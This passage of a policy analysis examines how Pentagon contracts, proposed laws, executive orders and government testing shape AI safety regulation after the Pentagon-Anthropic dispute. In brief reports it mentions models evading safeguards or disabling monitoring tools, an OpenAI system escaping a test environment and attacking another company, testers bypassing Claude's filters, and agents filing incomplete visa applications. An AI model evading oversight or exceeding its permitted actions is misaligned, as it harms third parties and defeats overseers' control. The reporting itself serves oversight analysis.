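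Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly. On CNBC he complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to most arms makers. In Lin's account, the two sides were by then disputing only mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Those limits may have been acceptable to the Pentagon, since OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

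### Dependence did not stop the penalty

The case fits poorly with the simplest version of the dependence view, which implies that officials will avoid excluding a supplier until a substitute is running. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic just before a war, when, by Michael's account, it had no other model in the same position on classified systems.

But officials found ways to reduce the harm from excluding Anthropic. They gave themselves six months' notice, signed OpenAI the same day and kept negotiating with Anthropic. In the six-month case of the earlier worked example, an immediate exclusion causes 60 units of harm and prevents 40. With six months' notice, the replacement is ready when the government stops using the model, so the 60 units fall to zero. However, the supplier's offense can keep doing harm in the meantime. If the 40 units build up evenly over 20 months, 12 of them occur during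 the six-month wait, and the exclusion still leaves the country 28 units better off.

Waiting is sensible only if the harm builds up slowly. A regulator who learned that a model could help someone start an epidemic could not let it run for another six months. The Pentagon could wait because its complaint was about a contract term. If officials had believed that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, using it in a war for months would have been reckless.

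As with fraud, the Pentagon believed it was the victim. It thought Anthropic's limits harmed its operations, so it had a strong reason to act. The dispute shows that officials will accept some disruption to get what the military wants, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept the same disruption to protect civilians from an unsafe model.

### What the Pentagon's leverage bought

The leverage view seems to fit this dispute only in part. Anthropic dropped most of its usage restrictions during negotiations with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon obtained something *because* it was a customer, which is the test set out earlier. But it used its buying power to remove restrictions that Anthropic considered necessary for safety, whereas the leverage view predicts that a government will use that power to obtain tests and security measures.

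The Pentagon's leverage also failed to make Anthropic drop its last two limits, which the company kept through the ultimatum, the loss of its Pentagon contracts and nine months of litigation, as its small income from government work would suggest. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic was a much bigger threat, since many companies that sell to the military are also its potential customers or partners. That power came from the Pentagon's purchases of everything other than Claude, and Lin held that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no authority to use it this way.

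Anthropic says the exclusion still cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company made this estimate while it was suing, and no court has tested it. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could bear the loss. On November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, with the FASCSA designation still in force.

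Other contractors may have drawn a different lesson, because few of them could survive such a dispute. An industry source told Nextgov/FCW in April, in remarks quoted by Washington Technology, that companies feared the administration would disqualify them for past decisions or public stances rather than for bad work. A smaller AI company that depends on federal contracts might now accept a lawful-use term without argument, or keep quiet about its doubts.

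The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also complicate future safety rules. The judges counted Claude's refusals as evidence that it was a risk to the military. If Congress required every lab to train its models to refuse certain dangerous requests, such as those about making pathogens, the models would sometimes refuse legitimate government researchers too, as Claude did at the CDC. A lab that complied could therefore give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it under a different federal rule. Legislators could avoid this by exempting government users or stating in the law that a required safeguard is not a supply-chain risk.

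A defense secretary who wanted safer models could also use this ruling. During oral argument in May, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model has that problem. Since the D.C. Circuit does not require proof of malice, the Pentagon might be able to exclude a lab whose model leaks data or ignores instructions, or threaten to exclude it unless it improves its testing. In this dispute, Hegseth used the power only to demand that Anthropic give up its limits.

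## Safety terms in military AI contracts

Other labs kept selling to the Pentagon after it excluded Anthropic, and parts of their contracts are now public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site sued to obtain, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI also published some of its own terms. The leverage view predicts that these contracts contain tests and security measures, while the dependence view predicts that they don't.

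### What a lawful-use term removes

AI companies normally sell their models under a usage policy that forbids some lawful uses. A lawful-use term sets that policy aside for the military. The Pentagon may then use the model for any purpose unless the Constitution, a statute or its own rules prohibit it.

Some of those remaining limits are firmer than others. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, binds the Pentagon regardless of its contracts. So does the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which only Congress can amend. But some of the rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change. If it relaxed the directive, a supplier's own ban on such weapons would still apply, while a lawful-use term would permit whatever the new version permitted.

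Hegseth's January order to put the term in every AI contract also included an instruction to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, quotes this instruction in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) and reads it as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, a model that refuses certain lawful requests would be a problem even if its maker had given up every written restriction. The General Services Administration has since proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies.

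The Pentagon could insist on the right to use a model for any lawful purpose and, in the same contract, require the lab to test the model for dangerous flaws, guard it against theft and report accidents.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27. It published some of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to it on March 2. Google's agreement followed in late April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes its wording from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters could not verify that report, according to The Jerusalem Post, but a source confirmed the lawful-use term to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

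| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
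| Safety filters | OpenAI runs them and says it keeps full discretion | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI says it has three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line because it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text dates the weapons directive but not the policies that require human control. Tillipman notes that nobody outside the deal can judge how this provision works without the full agreement.

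OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon can use the model only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs programs called classifiers that check how people use it. OpenAI staff with security clearances are also involved. Anthropic could not see or block the military's prompts. A working filter can stop a prohibited use as it happens, while a contract clause mostly gives the company grounds to complain afterward.

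But the contract also permits all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the filters will stay in place only as long as the Pentagon wants OpenAI's models enough to tolerate them.

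The surveillance clause has a similar weakness. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign group's contacts and the answer included detailed profiles of dozens of Americans, the Pentagon could reply that it never set out to monitor them. OpenAI's March 2 additions clarify that the ban covers personal data bought from commercial brokers, but they still prohibit only "deliberate" monitoring. Tillipman attributes these additions to public backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store.

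Google's terms look weaker. They give the company no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The wording leaves open whether mass surveillance would be acceptable with enough human oversight. Google says it remains committed to the principle that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It can also decline work. In February, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

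The Pentagon may have wanted fewer safeguards than it got. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. A low refusal rate isn't always dangerous, since a bomb-disposal team needs a model that will discuss explosives. Even on OpenAI's account, though, the Pentagon asked for a more compliant model, and the supplier defended the safeguard by rejecting the wording.

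The clauses that OpenAI and The Information made public mostly restrict how the military uses a model. They don't require either lab to secure its models against theft, report accidents or delay a release. The redacted parts may include such duties. OpenAI's February contract has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

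### Why a contract is a weak substitute for a law

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence. A contract binds only those who sign it, so the limits OpenAI added in March did not restrict the military's use of other companies' models. Google accepted looser terms eight weeks later. A civilian harmed by a faulty model usually has no right to enforce a contract between the Pentagon and its supplier.

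The parties can also rewrite a contract in private. OpenAI and the Pentagon changed theirs within three days of announcing it, without a hearing or a vote, and the public found out because Altman posted the change online. That change tightened the limits, but the same process could loosen them without any announcement. The four labs' July 2025 contracts have grown through amendments, and the government has redacted its descriptions of the new products and services.

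If a lab breaks a safety term, the agency that wants its product decides whether to object. For example, a contract might require a lab to fix a known flaw before it delivers an upgrade, but an officer who needs the upgrade this week can waive the requirement. A regulator with no use for the upgrade would have less reason to give way, although the Pentagon might still lobby it.

A lab has even less power when the Pentagon breaks the terms. Under the ordinary purchasing rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and contain only the remedies the parties negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms. Tillipman replies that the forbidden use would already have happened by then. A lab might not be free to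 leave, either. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was available.

Many models reach the military inside another company's product, and a separate private agreement may set the terms of their use. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes an example from the drone-swarm contest that Google left. The software company Applied Intuition led a successful entry that was to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. That use would cross OpenAI's red line if translating an order counts as directing a weapon, and it isn't obvious who would decide.

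Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that government agencies most often treat AI as ordinary commercial software and buy it on commercial terms. This is quick, but the agency starts from what the company offers everyone else and has to negotiate for anything more.

Safety terms, such as a requirement that a model be reliable, are also worth little if the buyer has to take the supplier's word that they are met. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Meanwhile, industry leaders are taking a larger part in policy on how the military should buy, test and oversee the technologies they sell. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill warned that the defense bill Congress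 was then considering would weaken testing requirements and reduce the cost data that contractors disclose.

### What the Pentagon learns as a customer

One advantage of contracts over laws is that an agency can write them while a product is still being developed. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements for suppliers, because a legal review of a finished weapon comes too late to influence its design. Contract terms could also have effects beyond the military. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and that the conditions it sets can become de facto rules elsewhere.

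The July 2025 contracts gave the Pentagon some of the information that a safety regulator would want. All four labs agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and what future models may be able to do. They also agreed to take part in simulated crises and "risk forecasting" exercises, in which they warn the Pentagon about dangers they expect from future models. This is good evidence for the leverage view, since officials obtained these briefings as customers, without a new law.

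Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs have a conflict of interest in assessing their own products. In her view, their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by comparing the forecasts with what its own staff see when they use the models. But the labs also comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI, which means they help their customer decide what it needs.

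### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using defense contracts to impose much firmer duties on AI companies. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days after enactment to issue regulations for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

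These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about:

- their security policies and practices, and who has access to model training and to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- suspected incidents affecting a model's security, integrity or availability, including unauthorized access, theft and sabotage;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted on its own without prompting or behaved in other worrying ways.

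Each company would certify at least once every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem was "material", meaning significant.

The company can take more than seven days to report an incident, because the seven-day deadline runs from the day it decides the incident is material. If engineers notice on March 1 that a model has switched off a monitoring tool, and the company decides on March 20 that this is material, its report is due on March 27, almost four weeks after the discovery. If the company instead found out on March 1 that someone had stolen the model, it would have to report the theft by March 4.

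The bill would require a company to describe its defenses and report a theft, but following the Pentagon's advice on preventing one would be voluntary. Reporting might still improve security, because executives may prefer fixing a weakness to describing it to a large customer every three months. As Vincent describes it, though, the bill doesn't require a lab to pass a test before releasing a model, and the reports go to the Pentagon rather than the public.

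The four contracts from July 2025 each have a ceiling of $200 million, so they meet the threshold if the Pentagon counts the most it might spend, but may fall short if it counts what it has actually spent. A lab with no large military contract would be exempt, however dangerous its models. A lab that found the duties too burdensome could stop selling to the Pentagon, and a company with OpenAI's revenue could afford to do so.

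Even so, the bill is the strongest evidence that defense purchases can support safety regulation. It would make reporting dangerous model behavior mandatory without waiting for Congress to agree on a law for the whole industry, and it has a sponsor from each party. Gillibrand spoke of missing guardrails, while Banks, the Republican sponsor, emphasized insider threats and foreign theft. Leicht expected Republican support on roughly those grounds.

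Pentagon officials could already ask for most of this information in their contracts. Two senators' proposal to require them to collect it suggests that they haven't done so consistently, although the redactions make it impossible to be sure. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### The defense authorization acts

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so legislators often use it for AI measures that would have trouble passing as separate bills. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many aim to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but others require the Pentagon to develop standards for using it. MeriTalk reported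 that Congress left out a proposal to override state AI laws.

Lawfare summarizes the main safety provisions:

| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1533 | The Pentagon creates a framework for assessing AI, with testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles |
| 1061 | Congress gets more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis |
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies track the safety, effectiveness and lawfulness of the AI they buy or build |
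| 6603 | The intelligence agencies set testing standards for common uses, according to risk |

Under lawful-use terms, the Pentagon's lawyers decide in practice what a contract allows. Section 1061 partly makes up for this weakness by letting legislators see some of the lawyers' reasoning. The testing provisions are closer to what the leverage view predicts, but they place duties on the agencies and affect a lab only if an agency makes them conditions of sale. A committee draft of the act dealt with suppliers more directly. Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* explains that the draft called for a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, covering risks from employees, tampering and leaked data. It also let the secretary write requirements for contractors into the department's purchasing rules.

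For fiscal 2027, legislators proposed several measures aimed at the labs:

- In June, Representative Ronny Jackson offered a House amendment under which the Pentagon would advise AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, states that nothing in it requires a contractor to adopt any of the advice.
- Senators Adam Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment on collaboration against foreign threats and AI security risks, which the Congressional Record lists as ordered to lie on the table. That means it was available for the Senate to take up later.
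- A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, lists the kinds of incidents with frontier models that would call for notice to the Pentagon. The text published by the U.S. Congress includes any incident for which the secretary decides that national security requires timely notice.

The fiscal 2027 act was unfinished at the start of December. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House and Senate were still negotiating a joint text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. By then the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran.

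*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties in the House wanted to add limits on AI chip exports. These limits would restrain the chipmaker Nvidia, which had become a Pentagon AI supplier in May. But they would protect American technology from China rather than make models safer for the public.

### Whether eight suppliers reduce dependence

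On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A New York Times story in the Miami Herald described the standard as "any lawful use", the term Anthropic had resisted. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some companies were still settling the details and that the Pentagon did not say what it would pay or when the models would be available.

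Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In the earlier example, losing the only model caused 10 units of harm a month. If four labs share that work equally and the others can take over from any one of them within a month, excluding a lab causes only 2.5 units of harm. A regulator can then penalize a lab with much less fear of the consequences.

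However, the Pentagon may still depend heavily on the labs as a group. If all four models have the same dangerous flaw and a regulator suspends them for the six months the labs take to fix it, the loss is 60 units, the same as with a single irreplaceable supplier. If easy access to several models has also led the military to use AI for twice as much work, the loss rises to 120. Extra suppliers also wouldn't help the Pentagon avoid the delays that a general safety law may cause. Buying from more companies should therefore make officials more willing to punish one lab, but no more willing to accept rules for the whole industry.

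The eight companies also differ from one another. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were among the frontier labs that the Pentagon hired in 2025. Reflection is a newer startup backed by Nvidia. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Toh and Ayoub note that both, along with Google and Oracle, already shared a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. If several labs' models run on one company's servers, a penalty against that company could interrupt them all.

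Having more suppliers also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power, which it could use to get safer models. For example, it could require every lab to pass the same security test, and a lab that refused would lose the work to its competitors. So far, competition seems to have favored looser terms. In March, Altman predicted that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". Google reached a more permissive agreement within two months.

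The government can also reduce its dependence by owning more of the technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The request was part of a $350 billion package that had no clear path through Congress when legislators left for the November elections. Government data centers would reduce the military's reliance on cloud companies, but the military would still need the labs' models.

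Open models, whose developers let others run their own copies, could help more. Michael said the Pentagon was including them for the first time in this effort. If an open model is good enough for the job, the Pentagon can keep using its copy even if a regulator penalizes the developer or the company fails. But the developer could not recall a dangerous version, so the Pentagon itself would have to find the flaw and stop using the model.

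## Government testing of new models before release

The officials who have tested unreleased models most closely work for a small civilian office in the Commerce Department. If the leverage view is right, their findings should have led to stricter requirements for the labs. But between 2023 and 2026, the government dropped the main federal requirement to report safety tests, even as it gained access to more companies' models.

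### From a duty to report to a request for access

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required any company using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model weights and the results of its safety tests. That threshold was more than any model then known had used. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic.

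President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, interprets the repeal as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. Dependence on the labs does not explain the repeal well, because Trump had campaigned on it and the Pentagon did not sign its contracts with the four labs until six months later.

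The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models for testing before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier lab.

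The institute's future looked doubtful in early 2025. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting it in a round of mass firings, and Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as cover for "censorship and regulations". The dependence view holds the opposite, that officials invoke national security to shield companies from regulation.

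CAISI kept testing anyway and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can learn much more from these versions than from a model that refuses every dangerous request, because they can see what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

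### What the testers found

CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek but little about American models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes. The best public examples of its work come from the labs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to control the session remotely and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found ways around Claude's safety filters, and that it had restructured part of the system in response.

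In these cases, access let government testers find problems, and fixing those problems made the products safer. But the labs decided whether to fix the problems and whether to announce them, so outsiders can't tell how many went unfixed. CAISI also got its access through testing agreements rather than purchases. The cases are therefore better evidence for the value of government testing than for the benefits of the government being a customer.

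It is harder to find a release that CAISI's tests delayed. In the summer of 2026 the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a release to approved partners, but neither step was part of the testing agreements. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The article mentions no change to either model as a result.

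Only the government can do certain tests well. In Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler gives the example of checking whether a model knows and might leak classified information. The report puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30. The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. OpenAI takes in that much in a little over two hours at its third-quarter rate.

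Testing is also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at an agent's final result. A tester might confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss that it had first sent the traveler's card number to the wrong website. To catch that error, the tester has to examine every step the agent took.

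In May, the White House began to restrict what CAISI could share. The center deleted its announcement of the new agreements after a few days, at the White House's request. Gold's sources said the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

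These restrictions made it harder for technical findings to inform the rules. CAISI's staff had studied unreleased models from several labs but could not explain their findings in public or in meetings with the other agencies working on AI policy. The reported motive was to protect the White House's plans for its order, not military suppliers.

### How the June 2026 order works

Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but postponed it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites concern that the earlier version could make American AI less competitive. If those accounts are right, industry leaders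 lobbied against the order and got a weaker one. That looks more like regulatory capture than an agency's fear of losing a supplier, though Carpenter and Moss would also want proof that the change harmed the public.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

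1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how capable models are at cyber operations.
2. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
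5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days in the order are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, though several news reports describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a lab plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1. Government testers could start on September 1, two months before the public gets the model. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so the lab could hand over the model on September 29 and still take part.

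If the testers found a serious flaw, the order would give them no power to stop the release. It states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials would have to persuade the lab to wait or find the power in another law.

The order's tests also cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside the review, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Some accidents also happen before a lab is ready to share a model, so a review tied to a release date could come too late to prevent them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's software escaped a testing environment and attacked another company, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

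How voluntary the review is depends on what a lab expects if it declines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the review a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). After seeing the government take Anthropic's models off the market, another lab might submit its own to avoid the same treatment. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing time for the review in their release schedules.

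Fear of export controls would make labs cooperate with testing even if the government bought nothing from them, but purchases may have played some part. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that companies were pitching ideas in August to keep receiving federal contracts.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said the framework was final but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia and said they would not make it public. The White House still had not released it on September 10, when CBS News published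 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

TechCentral.ie reported that the framework exempts open models, probably to help American companies compete with Chinese developers. From a safety standpoint this is backwards, because a model that its developer can't recall needs testing most. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they might include open models later.

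Military dependence doesn't explain the exemption for open models well. OpenAI and Google had both agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, yet their closed models fall under the framework. The Pentagon began adopting open models only in May. If officials had wanted to shield the suppliers they relied on most, they would have exempted closed models first.

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework will keep changing. The security argument is strongest for the tests themselves. A foreign government that saw them would learn which kinds of attack worry American agencies, and a lab that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Labs may also be more candid about a model's weaknesses if they know hackers and rivals won't read the results. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing such details in federal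 systems already makes those systems a target.

The main argument for voluntary participation is speed. Officials can agree on tests with a few labs in weeks and revise them when the models change, while a law could be out of date soon after it takes effect. Trump also said he did not want restrictions to leave the United States "second to China". The order attributes American leadership in AI partly to the administration's refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation".

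Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the program works. A company deciding whether to take part needs to know which models qualify, how long a review lasts and what the government may do with the results. Secrecy also makes a voluntary program less effective, because companies that officials did not brief may stay out, as Semafor reported. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

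### The White House Accord and its overseer

After more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump turned to what he called "tremendous self-policing". On September 29 he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026):

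- internal controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats as well as unintended hacking by the model itself;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
- outside auditors who assess the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

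The Accord covers more dangers than the June order, and its controls apply during training, when some of the accidents happened. But none of its four layers includes testing by a government. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

| Arrangement | Who tests the model | Must labs take part? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
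| 2023 executive order | The lab, which reports the results to the government | Yes, above the size threshold | The order, but not the reports |
| Agreements of 2024 and 2026 | CAISI | No | A few evaluations, until the pause in 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | No | The order, but not the framework |
| White House Accord | The lab and outside auditors | No | A one-page text |

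On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. At its first meeting it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). Clayton said the members had also agreed on how to ensure that companies carry out the Accord.

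He went further on October 17, saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering whether to make AI developers report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That would be a safety rule, and its advocate runs an office whose agencies use the labs' models, which gives some support to the leverage view. However, in his example, Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Officials learned about that danger because it affected a government website, not because they had tested or bought the model.

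According to the Associated Press, the administration still had not said by November 8 how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the Accord. It had renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring the center more influence and money.

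### Who outside the administration can check

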